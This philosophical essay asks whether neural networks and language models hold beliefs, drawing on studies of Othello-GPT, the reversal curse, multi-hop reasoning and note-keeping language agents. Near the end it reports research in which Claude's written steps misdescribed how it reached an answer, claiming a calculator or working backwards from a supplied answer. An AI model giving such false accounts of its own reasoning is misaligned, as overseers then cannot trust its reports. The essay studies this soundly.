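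The remaining option is chatting, where a model seems to change its answer in response to a reason we give it. Gottlieb and colleagues deny that the model is acting on the reason. They argue that acting on a reason requires believing it, and that a language model's beliefs would be in its weights, which stay fixed during a chat. They also consider whether a chat could work by directing the model's attention. But on the account they use, we can assess attention as rational or irrational only when an inference controls it, so we would first need to know whether the model makes inferences.

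The argument about fixed weights is unconvincing. They cite Chalmers for the view that beliefs are in the weights, but he places only stored beliefs there and looks for active ones in the activations. They also count passing judgements as thoughts, alongside lasting beliefs. A man with severe amnesia may be unable to form new long-term memories, but if you tell him that the bakery is closed, he can decide to go to the supermarket instead. He has responded to a reason, even though he will soon forget it.

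Their test also gives the wrong result for the variable-following network. Gradual feedback produced everything the network does, and by their reasoning a new program wouldn't give it a reason, because its weights stay fixed while it reads. The test would therefore class its transitions as associative. But when we change the first line to b = 3, the network follows the chain to the new value. If it had merely associated z with 8, it would still answer 8. The test goes wrong because it classifies a procedure by how the system learned it. In *The New Associationism* (2026), Rothschild separates the two. He argues that deep learning supports a modest associationism about *learning*, because gradual correction of errors is so powerful, but that its successes also depend on architectures far beyond anything the associationists imagined.

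Gottlieb and colleagues also mention evidence that transformers don't use variable binding. Given the work of Wu and colleagues and of Feng and Steinhardt, that can't be true of transformers in general, though the main argument doesn't depend on it. Their stronger point is that a mind could have structured thoughts and still move between them by association, if the structure played no part in the transition. The experiment that swapped only the letters addresses this directly, because changing one part of the structure changed the answer.

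Language models may well do some things by association, as GPT-2's trouble with blond pilots and the human tendency to accept bad arguments for believable conclusions both suggest. The claim that they think *only* by association is much harder to defend.

Gottlieb and colleagues also object that a circuit that makes inferences inside a model doesn't show that the model itself makes them, just as our visual systems may make inferences when we see, even though we don't. This hardly matters for the variable-following network, which, like Network A, is too limited to have beliefs even if it makes inferences. The question is more open for language models. The binding tags that Feng and Steinhardt found work across several tasks, which is some evidence that the tags don't belong to a single specialised part.

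## A network with an internal map of a game board

The network that followed variables kept its letters and digits separable, like the words in a sentence. Some philosophers think belief doesn't require separable parts. Frank Ramsey, who worked in Cambridge in the 1920s (and is not the William Ramsey of Networks A and B), described a belief as "a map of neighbouring space by which we steer". David Lewis, David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson took this seriously as an alternative to the language of thought. Lewis added that if the mind holds one large map, it is misleading to count beliefs, because "beliefs" is then like "the blues", a plural that doesn't refer to several separate things.

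Suppose Ruth draws a map with Barton 12 miles east of Ashby and Corley 5 miles north of Barton. She has entered only two facts, but the map also shows that Corley is 13 miles from Ashby, since √(12² + 5²) = 13, and lies east-north-east of it. If she adds Dutton 5 miles north of Ashby, the map will also show how far Dutton is from Barton and Corley. With 50 towns, 50 marks would give her 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 distances.

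A thinker with a list of sentences would need Pythagoras's theorem, or an equivalent rule, to get from the first two facts to the third, while Ruth can just measure the distance on her map with a ruler. Measuring is still a process that takes time, but it works for any two towns and doesn't use sentences as premises. So a map can supply at least some of the orderly consequences that Fodor explained by rules operating on inner sentences.

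### What a map lets in and leaves out

Ruth has never measured the distance from Ashby to Corley. When someone asks how far it is in a straight line, she adds 12 and 5 and says 17 miles. On one natural view, the content of a map is the set of possible worlds in which the map is accurate. The distance is 13 miles in all of those worlds, so the view implies that Ruth believes it is 13 miles even as she says 17. It also implies that she believes every theorem of geometry, and that the distance is 13 miles or Caesar had red hair. The problem of logical omniscience therefore returns, even though her map contains no sentences or rules.

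A defender of the map view could say that Ruth believes only what she can quickly read off the map. That seems reasonable, but then her beliefs depend on her skill at reading the map as well as on the map. We would need something like Elga and Rayo's tables to specify what information is available to her for each task.

Maps also can't easily show some kinds of information. Suppose Ruth learns only that a town called Elton is not in the valley. She can't mark Elton without putting it somewhere in particular. If she leaves it off, her map looks just as it would if she had never heard of Elton. To show a disjunction, such as that Elton is either north or south of the river, she needs two maps or a special symbol. She can draw a church in every town on the map, but that doesn't show whether towns beyond its edge have churches. Elisabeth Camp, who wrote a well-known defence of thinking with maps,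 argued that extra conventions can handle some negative and disjunctive information, but that general claims are harder. Each new convention also makes the map a little more like a language.

A board game avoids most of these problems. Every square is in one of a few states, including "empty", and the board itself doesn't have to display any general claims.

### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour. For example, if A4 is empty, your opponent has a disc on B4 and you have one on C4, you can play on A4, and the disc on B4 becomes yours. A disc can change colour many times, so you can't read the current board directly from a list of moves.

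In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue such lists, using 20 million games of random legal moves. The network never saw a board or the rules. The squares were represented by arbitrary tokens, of which there were only 60 because the four central squares start out full. Training reduced the rate at which its top-ranked move was illegal from 93 per cent to 0.01 per cent. Memorising games can't explain this, because a version trained without any games that opened at C5, one of the four possible first moves, still chose illegal moves only 0.02 per cent of the time.

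Li and colleagues tested whether the network kept track of the board by training probes to read from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Nonlinear probes, which were small neural networks, were wrong 1.7 per cent of the time, compared with 26.2 per cent on an untrained network. Linear probes, which can only add up weighted activations, were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time. So, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the nonlinear probes, rather than the network, may have computed the board.

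Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely removed the doubt by using linear probes to read whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). At the best layer these probes were right 99.6 per cent of the time, compared with about 75 per cent for linear probes that read whether a disc was black or white.

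Writing the states as numbers helps explain the difference. Let "mine" be 1 and "yours" −1, and let black's turn be 1 and white's turn −1. A disc is black if it is mine on black's turn (1 × 1 = 1) or yours on white's turn (−1 × −1 = 1), and white in the other two cases. The colour depends on the product of the two numbers, and no weighted sum of them sorts all four cases correctly. So a network can hold everything needed to work out the colours even though a linear probe can't read them. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) retested the same network and found linear accuracies of 98.6 per cent for "mine" and "yours" and 74.5 per cent for black and white. Information about where the players had placed discs could explain the second figure, but not the first.

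To check whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues changed the activations until the probe gave a different colour for one square. In the example above, if C4 changes from your disc to your opponent's, it no longer helps to make A4 a legal move. They then compared the network's most probable moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each illegal move included and each legal move missed as an error. The intervention reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12. It worked even on boards that no legal game could produce, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

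Nanda and colleagues got the same effect more simply. They added a fixed vector to the activations in the direction their probe associated with "mine" or "yours", and errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding a vector in the "empty" direction erased a disc, and errors fell from 2.73 to 0.02.

Ramsey, Stich and Garon challenged their critics to find a hidden order in a network with distributed representations, and these experiments bear on that challenge. Othello-GPT spreads its information about 64 squares over the same 512 activations, yet researchers can change how it represents one square and get moves that fit the change. This order is in the activations, which represent the board at one moment in a game, so we learn less from it about how the weights store lasting information. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) accordingly treats Othello-GPT as an example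 of tracking a changing situation rather than storing a fixed fact.

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the test with seven kinds of model, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and found further support for an internal map of the board, so the finding doesn't rest on one small network.

### How the network works out the board

A person following a game from a list of moves would update the board after each move. Othello-GPT can't do that for a whole game because it has only eight layers. Nanda and colleagues note that updating the board one move at a time would take about as many layers as there are moves, up to 60.

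Millière and Buckner cite a 2024 investigation which suggests that the network relies on a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of separate and sometimes conflicting rules. One of its units responds when a player has just moved at A4 and there are already discs at B4 and C4. It pushes the network towards representing B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to that player. This is often right, because a disc at A4 may well have trapped its neighbours. It can be wrong when the move trapped discs along some other line, but later layers usually correct the mistake. The unit does not respond to the same pattern one row down.

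Fodor thought that a mind without sentence-like structure would need a separate connection for each inference. Othello-GPT comes close to working that way, which is feasible because the board is small. A mind that had to combine beliefs about trains, hotels and butlers would need far more connections, so the network is a weak counterexample to Fodor's argument about general reasoning.

A network can build a good map of the board from a bag of rough rules, and the interventions show that this network uses its map, whatever method it used to build it. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) still describes the network as first updating the board and then using it to find legal moves.

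The two steps don't fully explain how the network finds moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the network often had the right moves at an earlier layer than the right board. Few squares are empty by then, and a larger share of them are legal moves, so a simpler method may be enough. But changing a square in the network's internal map during the second half of a game still changed the moves as expected, with errors falling from 1.99 to 0.11. The network probably has more than one way of finding a move, like the variable-following network with its first-line shortcut.

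A better reason to hesitate over the word "map" is that when researchers change C4, the other squares stay as they were, whereas when Ruth moves Corley, its distances from all the other towns change at once. The consequences of changing C4 for legal moves come from rules in later layers. We could equally describe the network's board as a list of 64 short sentences, such as "C4 is mine", though it isn't much of a language either, since it can't express a conditional. Li and colleagues did find that their probes' weights for neighbouring squares formed a rough grid, so the network seems to have learned something about which squares are next to each other. But the experiments don't show that it draws conclusions from the layout alone, as Ruth does.

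### Do such maps hold together?

Choosing legal moves is weaker evidence of a map than it looks. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random will choose a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, even though it keeps no record of the board.

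They propose two stricter tests. Let L(s) be the set of continuations that a model allows after a sequence of moves s.

- If s and t lead to the same position, L(s) and L(t) should be the same.
- If s and t lead to different positions, L(s) and L(t) should differ where the rules say they do.

Vafa and colleagues first applied the tests to transformers trained on directions for driving around Manhattan. One, trained on random routes, almost always chose a turn that existed, and a linear probe could identify the current intersection 99 per cent of the time. But it failed the first test for half the positions. When they reconstructed a street map from its routes, the map had streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. Another model, trained on shortest routes, did worse on both tests. It produced valid routes 99 per cent of the time, but only 69 per cent when random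 detours replaced 1 per cent of its turns.

Millière and Buckner cite this work to support the view that Othello-GPT lacks a single consistent method. The Othello results are more mixed than that, because Li and colleagues had trained two versions of the network, one on random games and the other on games from human championships.

| | Random games | Championship games |
|---|---|---|
| Games used in training | 20 million | about 112,000 |
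| First choice illegal | 0.01% | 5.17% |
| Lowest error of nonlinear probes | 1.7% | 9.4% |
| Vafa and colleagues' two tests | does well on both | does poorly on both |
| Play after forced detours | nearly perfect | fails immediately |

The version that made Othello-GPT famous therefore has a coherent board, at least judging by its moves. The amount of training data may explain some of the difference, but probably not all. In the Manhattan experiments, a model trained on 31 million slightly varied shortest routes scored no better on the first test than one trained on 2.9 million strictly shortest routes. Random games and routes also expose a network to positions that purposeful players and drivers avoid.

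The first test also connects with Stalnaker's view of belief, on which two sets of statements have the same content if they leave the same possibilities open. Another experiment used puzzles in which three people sit in three seats, and statements such as "A is in seat 1" rule out some of the arrangements. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, solved every puzzle in which the statements fixed the whole arrangement, but it scored only 0.21 out of 1 for treating equivalent sets of statements alike. It is an old model, and people would make mistakes here too. Still, its answers depended on how it had received the information, which a set of possible worlds leaves out.

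Vafa, Chang and colleagues later tested whether networks trained on Othello would use the board to learn a new task, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the networks further on a small number of labelled games. A network that relied on the board should give two games the same label if they had reached the same position. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for this, and one with no Othello training scored 0.71. The trained one was also worse at telling different boards apart, scoring 0.62 against 0.84, and it was more likely to confuse boards that had the same legal moves. When the researchers trained a model to output the whole board, it often got squares wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves.

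This is consistent with the probe results. Further training changes the weights, so the study measures what a network learns easily. A network can contain an accurate board without using it for a new task. But the finding matters for belief, because a belief should be usable for many goals. Othello-GPT uses its board only to choose legal moves, much as Evans's rat used its information about the food only to avoid it.

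### Chalmers's thought log

Chalmers would still credit Othello-GPT with attitudes of a kind. His generalized propositional attitudes include map-like states, whose content might be a set of possible worlds or a spatial structure rather than something sentence-like. He thinks the probes and interventions together are good evidence that the network represents the state of the board. He also holds that we can describe a system in terms of its attitudes even if it has no language of thought. This seems right, since we can describe Ruth's map in English even though the map contains no English sentences.

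Chalmers would like researchers to build what he calls a thought logging system, which would record as many of an AI system's attitudes as possible over time. The log of a chess program might record the goal of winning, then a judgment, with 0.8 confidence, that moving the queen to f8 will win, then the goal of making that move. An extended version would also record which attitudes led to which. In a case like Clouseau's, it would show whether he relied on the train or the hotel. Chalmers traces the project to Lewis, who in 1974 imagined working out what a man called Karl believes and wants from all the physical facts about him. Nobody has all those facts about a person, but engineers can inspect every weight and activation in a network.

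Even so, a complete log may be impossible. Chalmers says that a system that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. An Othello board has 64 × 63 / 2 = 2,016 pairs of squares. For each pair we can form nine statements of the form "the first square is in state X or the second is in state Y", and five of them are true. So 64 facts about the squares yield 10,080 true disjunctions of this simple kind.

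He suggests recording only active attitudes, or only the most significant ones. For Othello-GPT, a list of 64 entries would be enough. That keeps the log manageable but doesn't settle whether the system believes the disjunctions. As with Ruth, we have to decide whether belief extends to everything that follows from the map or only to what the system can use. The narrower choice suits a log better, because a disjunction that never affects a move doesn't help anyone predict the system's moves.

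The history of Othello-GPT also shows how a log could go wrong. A probe detects only what researchers train it to detect, and they first looked for black and white pieces. A log built from those linear probes would have been wrong roughly a quarter of the time. Researchers could compare the Othello probes with the true board, but for a language model that discusses the world at large, nobody can list all the relevant propositions in advance, and people often disagree about which are true.

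### Map users and mapmakers

Even a perfect log of the board wouldn't show what else the network can do. Yiling Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, argues that having a usable map doesn't show an ability to make one. For example, two systems could have the same map of six places and the same method of finding routes. Each can find the shortest way between any two places, including routes nobody has asked about. Both then receive reports about a different set of paths between six places, covering all 15 possible connections. One system draws a new map from the reports, while the other keeps the old one. No question about the first map would have revealed this difference.

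A system might also be able to install a new map from a complete description but unable to work it out from separate observations, even if those observations contain all the information it needs.

Wu's argument is sound. It claims only that one ability doesn't guarantee the other, and leaves open whether any actual network lacks the second. The AI researcher Andrew Ng had taken the Othello experiments as evidence that language models build models of the world and, to a limited extent, understand it. On Wu's analysis, the experiments support the claim that an internal board guides the network's moves, but they don't show that the trained network could work out the rules of another game.

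Othello-GPT may deserve slightly more credit than this, by the standard of the six places. Each new game is like a fresh set of reports, from which the network works out a board that may never have appeared in its training. In that sense it constantly makes new maps, though always of the same kind. It may even be able to repair them. In one example, Li and colleagues changed one square at a middle layer, but the next layer changed it back, and they had to repeat the change at later layers to make it last. This correction is modest, because the list of moves had supported the original colour all along. Learning something new about the board is harder. In the 2025 experiments by Vafa and colleagues, training on millions of Othello games gave the transformer no advantage in learning labels that depended only on the board.

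## Two facts learned separately, and reasoning in written steps

Othello-GPT could represent the board accurately and still fail to use that representation in a new way. Language models can have similar trouble with a single sentence. Someone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can answer both "Who was Tereshkova?" and "Who was the first woman in space?" Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that the language models of the time could often answer only one of these questions. A model that learned "A is B" in training did not thereby learn "B is A".

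### The reversal curse

Berglund and colleagues invented people and facts, so that no model could have read about them before. One group of facts put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Another put the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Each group had 30 facts, each in 30 wordings. A third group appeared in both orders, to give the models a chance to learn that such sentences can be turned round. The researchers trained GPT-3, a language model from 2020, on all three groups and then questioned it about the first two:

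| Order in training | Correct when the question kept the order | Correct when the question reversed it |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When a question described Daphne Barrington, GPT-3 gave her name no higher a probability than another name from the training set, whereas a person who can't recall a name will usually find the right one more plausible than a random one. Larger versions of GPT-3 did no better than smaller ones, and adding more facts and wordings didn't help.

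The researchers also asked GPT-4 about the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time. When they gave it the parents it had named and asked for a child, it named the celebrity at least once in ten tries for only 33 per cent of those parents. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This is weaker evidence than the first experiment, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4 was trained on, and OpenAI may have trained it to avoid giving out personal information. But Llama models without such training showed the same gap.

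Berglund and colleagues put each invented fact into the prompt, the text a model reads before it answers, and asked for it the other way round. They tested four sizes of GPT-3 in both directions. Seven of the eight scores were 100 per cent and the other was 97. So the models could make the inference when the sentence was in the prompt, but not when they had seen it only in training.

Swapping the words around "is" doesn't always give a valid inference. "Tom Cruise is an actor" doesn't imply that any given actor is Tom Cruise, so a model that reversed every sentence it read would draw invalid inferences. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore defines the test by inverse relations, such as "mother of" and "son of".

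### Why the order matters

A language model learns by predicting each word from the words before it. When it trains on the sentence about Uriah Hawthorne, it reads "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is" before it reaches the name, and training adjusts its weights to make "Uriah" more likely after those words. It doesn't have to predict "Abyssal Melodies" from "Uriah Hawthorne", because the title comes first. Berglund and colleagues call the adjustment "myopic", since it improves the current prediction without taking into account what the model might need to predict later.

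*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified transformer. We can picture the relevant weights as a table, with a row for each item the network might read and a column for each item it might produce. Training on "Daphne Barrington directed 'A Journey Through Time'" fills in the cell where Daphne's row meets the film's column, but the reverse question depends on the cell where the film's row meets Daphne's column. The theorem is that if the network trains only on sentences in the first order, all the cells for the reverse questions stay at zero, so the right name scores exactly the same as every wrong one. Berglund and colleagues saw much the same pattern in GPT-3's probabilities.

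If this explanation is right, a model trained differently should do better. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, a model that learns by filling in gaps in a text, where the missing words may come before the clue. On one set of reversed questions, GLM scored about 80 per cent and Llama 0. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) had some success reducing the problem by training a model on each text twice, once forwards and once backwards, with names kept intact.

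These remedies seem to work by teaching the model two separate facts, one for each direction, rather than one fact it can use both ways. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) examined models that had learned to answer reversed questions by predicting hidden words. If the model never had to predict the first item in a sentence during training, its accuracy on reversed questions fell to zero. In the models that succeeded, the internal representation of "A > B" was still far from that of "B < A".

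So researchers were still studying the problem in 2026, at least in models that learn only by predicting the next word. These experiments don't show how often it affects the most capable models. Those models are trained on so much text that most well-known facts appear in both orders, which hides the problem without removing it. Golovneva and colleagues point out that no amount of text is likely to cover everything, because a few facts come up constantly and most come up rarely.

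GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, just as Elga and Rayo's Jack knew his neighbour's flat from her name but not her name from the flat. Answering yes or no to whether GPT-4 believed that Pfeiffer's son was Tom Cruise would misdescribe it, as a similar answer would misdescribe Jack. On Stalnaker's view, "she is his mother" and "he is her son" express the same belief because they are true in the same possibilities, so GPT-4 had the belief but couldn't use it for every question. If beliefs are stored sentences, GPT-4 had one sentence and failed to derive the other. On both views it had the information, and it could in principle have found the answer by listing famous actors and naming each one's mother until it came to Mary Lee Pfeiffer.

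### Two facts that don't meet

Most explanations that appeal to beliefs require the believer to do more than reverse a sentence. Anna, for example, had to combine a belief about rain with one about umbrellas. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested whether language models can combine facts they learned separately. In one of their invented stories, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The model has to combine these two facts to work out where Russ's spouse was born.

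A model might fail to answer because it never learned whom Russ married. Or it might have learned only that Hay's husband is Russ, in which case the reversal curse could stop it from identifying Hay as Russ's spouse. Or it might be able to say whom Russ married, and where Hay was born, and still not combine the two facts. The model's output looks the same in all three cases, but only the last is a failure to combine beliefs.

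Balesni and colleagues designed their experiment to isolate it. They wrote 693 stories like this one and trained four models on the separate facts, always in the order that the question needed. For 450 of the stories, they also trained the models on the answer to the combined question, as examples. They tested the models on the other 243. The models recalled the separate facts almost perfectly, but when they had to give the combined answer straight away, they did no better than chance.

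The order of a transformer's layers could contribute to the failure, but it can't explain scores at chance. If the model stores Hay's birthplace in an early layer and Russ's marriage in a late one, the layer with the birthplace runs before the model has identified Hay. But if facts were scattered at random across the layers, the order would be right about half the time, and the model would score above chance. When the researchers forced the right order by training the first fact into the lower layers and the second into the upper ones, the model still failed.

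They suspect that the model fails to combine the two facts because it learned to use "Hay" differently in each. It learned to *produce* the word when learning about the marriage, and to continue after *reading* it when learning about the birthplace. The activations that lead the model to produce a word needn't resemble the ones it has after reading that word, so it may not be able to use the result of the first step to start the second. Balesni and colleagues offer this as a guess, but it fits their other results. The models did better when both facts were in the prompt, and when both appeared in the same training document, where the models could learn to go straight from Russ to Showing.

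The models also did better when one of the facts was real. In another experiment, the researchers taught a model invented facts, such as that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They then asked questions that also required a fact the model had learned from ordinary text, such as who created Nadia's favourite programming language. The model knew over 99 per cent of the invented facts and about 65 per cent of the real ones, and it answered about 20 per cent of the combined questions correctly. If knowing one fact is independent of knowing the other, it knew both facts for about 64 per cent of the questions (0.99 × 0.65), so it combined them in about 31 per cent of the cases where it could have (20 / 64). That rate is low, but the model can't have memorised the correct answers, because Nadia doesn't exist.

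### From Dallas to Austin

When both facts are real, a right answer is weaker evidence that the model combined them. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It may have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. But its training data included many texts that mention both cities, so it might have learned to associate Dallas with Austin directly.

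Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that the model does both. They built a substitute for the model out of "features", patterns of activity that often correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced which features activated which. One path led from Dallas to Texas, and then from Texas and "capital" to Austin, while a shortcut led directly from Dallas to Austin.

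Lindsey and colleagues also intervened on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for naming a capital. They then recorded the California features while the model read the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas. When they replaced the Texas features with these, the model's answer changed from Austin to Sacramento, so the model was using the middle step. This is the sort of evidence we wanted about Clouseau, who might have relied on the train or the hotel, and it comes from a model that learned both facts from ordinary text.

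It is evidence that such inferences happen, but it doesn't show that they are common. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose to write about the successes. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues tested models only on questions whose starting point and answer were unlikely to have appeared together in training. The best models combined the facts about 80 per cent of the time when the middle step was a country, but only about 5 per cent of the time when it was a year. A model's ability to combine two beliefs therefore depended heavily on what the beliefs were about. That falls well short of inferential promiscuity, though people don't combine all their beliefs equally well either.

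### Newer models

Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, asked models questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. The middle step is a number, like the years that Yang and colleagues' models struggled with. GPT-4, from 2023, answered 9.7 per cent of the two-step questions correctly. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from late 2025, answered 60 per cent of the two-step questions and 34 per cent of the three-step questions correctly. On four-step questions, every model was at or near chance. Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off, so Greenblatt used a workaround and allows a small chance that the model was sometimes still reasoning out of sight.

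OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra goes further. Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, told it to answer at once, and checked that it had produced no hidden reasoning text. For one question, Astra had to work out which inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname, and name the chemical element with that atomic number. Subramani then lengthened the question by describing Belgrade in a more and more roundabout way, and compared Astra with an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol:

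| How the question identified the city | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with "the Danube" replaced by "the longest river flowing through Ulm" | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with "Ulm" replaced by "the birth city of Albert Einstein" | 20% | 0% |

Astra has almost certainly learned that Einstein was born in Ulm, and it usually answers correctly if the question mentions Ulm. A missing fact is therefore unlikely to explain its drop from 62 to 20 per cent. The model seems to fail to combine facts it has, though this now happens after several steps instead of two. The numbers are rough, since Subramani, who calls the study unsystematic, wrote only 24 prompts and ran most of them 20 times on each model.

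Subramani suggests that Astra may benefit from a looped design, in which information goes through the same layers more than once. Such a model can look up a fact stored in an early layer after a later layer has supplied the name it needs. If this is right, some of the earlier failures came from how engineers arranged the layers, so those failures are weak evidence about learned networks in general.

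### The same question in written steps

Balesni and colleagues' models could also answer the question about Russ's spouse if they were allowed to write out their reasoning first. They failed when they had to answer directly, with "Showing" as the first word, which required them to identify Hay and then use Hay to find the city without writing down either step.

When the researchers ask for a step-by-step answer, the model writes that the person Russ is married to, Hay, was born in Showing. After writing "The person Russ is married to", it only has to recall the first fact it learned, that Russ is married to Hay. Because the model writes one word at a time and reads what it has already written, it can then use the name "Hay" to recall the second fact, where Hay was born, starting from the same written name as in training. With written steps, all four models answered most of these two-step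 questions correctly.

Writing also removes the limit that the number of layers sets on the length of a chain of inferences. The twelve-layer network that followed variables couldn't have followed a chain of fifty steps, but a network that writes down each result can use all its layers for every step. Millière and Buckner note that written steps let models solve serial problems they can't solve in a single pass. AI systems in 2026 produce computer-checked proofs of mathematical problems that had been open for decades, so an inability to reason at length doesn't explain their trouble with Einstein's birthplace.

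People depend on writing in much the same way. Cherniak's reader, who established that a = b and pages later that b = c, would have seen at once that a = c if she had kept a list. We would still say she held both beliefs without the list, and it would be odd to apply a stricter standard to the model that knows whom Russ married.

### Agents that keep notes in English

If a model can write down its steps, it can also write down what it has seen and what it plans to do, and reread it later. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, discuss "language agents", systems that combine a language model with files and a program for using them. Their main example is the inhabitants of a simulated town called Smallville. Each inhabitant has a file of English sentences recording its background, its goals and what it has observed. The program selects the sentences that seem important and relevant,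 and the language model uses them to draw general conclusions and plan the day. The conclusions and the plan also go into the file.

One of these agents started with the goal of organising a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other inhabitants, asked what activities they would like, and included their suggestions in its plans. It is hard to describe what these conversations had in common without mentioning the party. On that basis, an interpretationist would credit the agent with beliefs and desires. Most dispositionalists would agree, although Eric Schwitzgebel might treat it as a borderline case because he counts dispositions to conscious experience as part of belief.

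Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that even Fodor would have to agree. In 1987 he proposed that a psychological theory is committed to beliefs and desires if it describes states that meet three conditions:

1. They can be true or false, or can be assessed in some similar way.
2. They have causal powers.
3. Our everyday generalisations about beliefs and desires are largely true of them.

The sentences in an agent's file have meanings and affect what it does. Someone who wants to hold a party and believes that people come only if invited will tend to invite them, and the agent did the same. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that such agents satisfy the language of thought hypothesis, since "their language of thought is English!"

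This is a good reply to premise (3) of the argument against belief in networks, that learned networks lack sentence-like states. Even if the network has none, the agent has a file full of them. But the file isn't enough by itself. A shopping list also consists of meaningful words that affect what someone buys, and nobody thinks the list has beliefs. The processing must also respond to the parts of the sentences and their order, and in a language agent the network does the processing. If the network couldn't distinguish "John invited Mary" from "Mary invited John", having the sentences in the file wouldn't help. The binding tags that Feng and Steinhardt found suggest that language models can distinguish such sentences. So the agent may well meet Fodor's standard, but only with the help of structure inside the network.

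The file also helps by moving facts into the prompt, where even GPT-3 could reverse a sentence and Balesni and colleagues' models could combine two facts. An agent that had noted Russ's marriage and Hay's birthplace in its file would be much more likely to connect them than a network that had stored both in its weights.

### When the written steps are not the real ones

Treating a system's written sentences as beliefs assumes that they guide what it does, but sometimes they don't. When Anthropic's researchers gave Claude a hard calculation, it described using a calculator in its written steps. According to *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, the traced circuit showed that it had guessed incorrectly. When the researchers included an expected answer with the problem, Claude worked backwards, according to Anthropic's summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*. It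 settled on the number it should end up with and then found steps that would lead there.

Other evidence is less direct. Millière and Buckner report that the logical validity of a model's written steps can have surprisingly little to do with whether its answer is correct, and that models sometimes do better after training on steps that make no sense. Greenblatt found that adding the numbers from 1 to 300 after a question raised Gemini's score on two-step questions from 46 to 60 per cent. The numbers were unrelated to the question, so something other than their content must have helped, perhaps the extra room to compute. An improvement with written steps therefore doesn't prove that the model is using the content of those steps.

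To find out, we can change a written step and see whether the answer changes. If we replaced "Hay" with the name of someone born in another city and the model went on to name that city, its answer would depend on the written name. This is the same kind of test as replacing Texas with California. We would expect deleting the sentence about the calculator to leave the number unchanged.

Fodor's second condition needs tightening, because even a false report of how a model got its answer has causal powers. Such a report affects what the model writes next and may well convince a reader. To be a belief, a sentence should have the effects that a belief *with that content* would have. The sentence about the calculator fails this test. The goal of holding a party seems to pass it, since the agent went out and invited people. Evidence of misreporting is therefore a reason to check particular sentences,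 and it counts most heavily against those in which a system explains its own behaviour. What people say does not always guide them either. Ben, for example, said that he would take the long way round and then drove towards the closed bridge.

### The network, or the network with its notes?

The same language model, GPT-3.5, ran every agent in Smallville, but at the start only one agent had a note about the party. If the belief about the party had belonged to the network, every agent would have had it, including those that hadn't yet heard about it. The belief must therefore belong to the agent, meaning the network together with the agent's file and the program that connects them. But every agent could use what the network had learned about Valentine's Day in training, even if its file didn't mention it.

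A belief can arguably be stored outside the thing that thinks, though some philosophers will object. Suppose the man with severe amnesia writes in a notebook that the bakery is closed, and checks the notebook every morning before he goes out. When he walks to the supermarket, it seems natural to say he believes the bakery is closed. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a notebook used like this can be part of its owner's mind. The case for the agent is at least as good, since it never has to remember to look at its file: the program supplies the relevant sentences whenever the model makes a plan.

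We can then add a language agent's file to the two places where Chalmers looks for beliefs, the weights and the activations. Beliefs stored in the file become active when the network reads them. The models that learned about Russ and Hay had both beliefs in their weights. The network alone could not infer from them that Russ's spouse was born in Showing, but the network with its written notes could.

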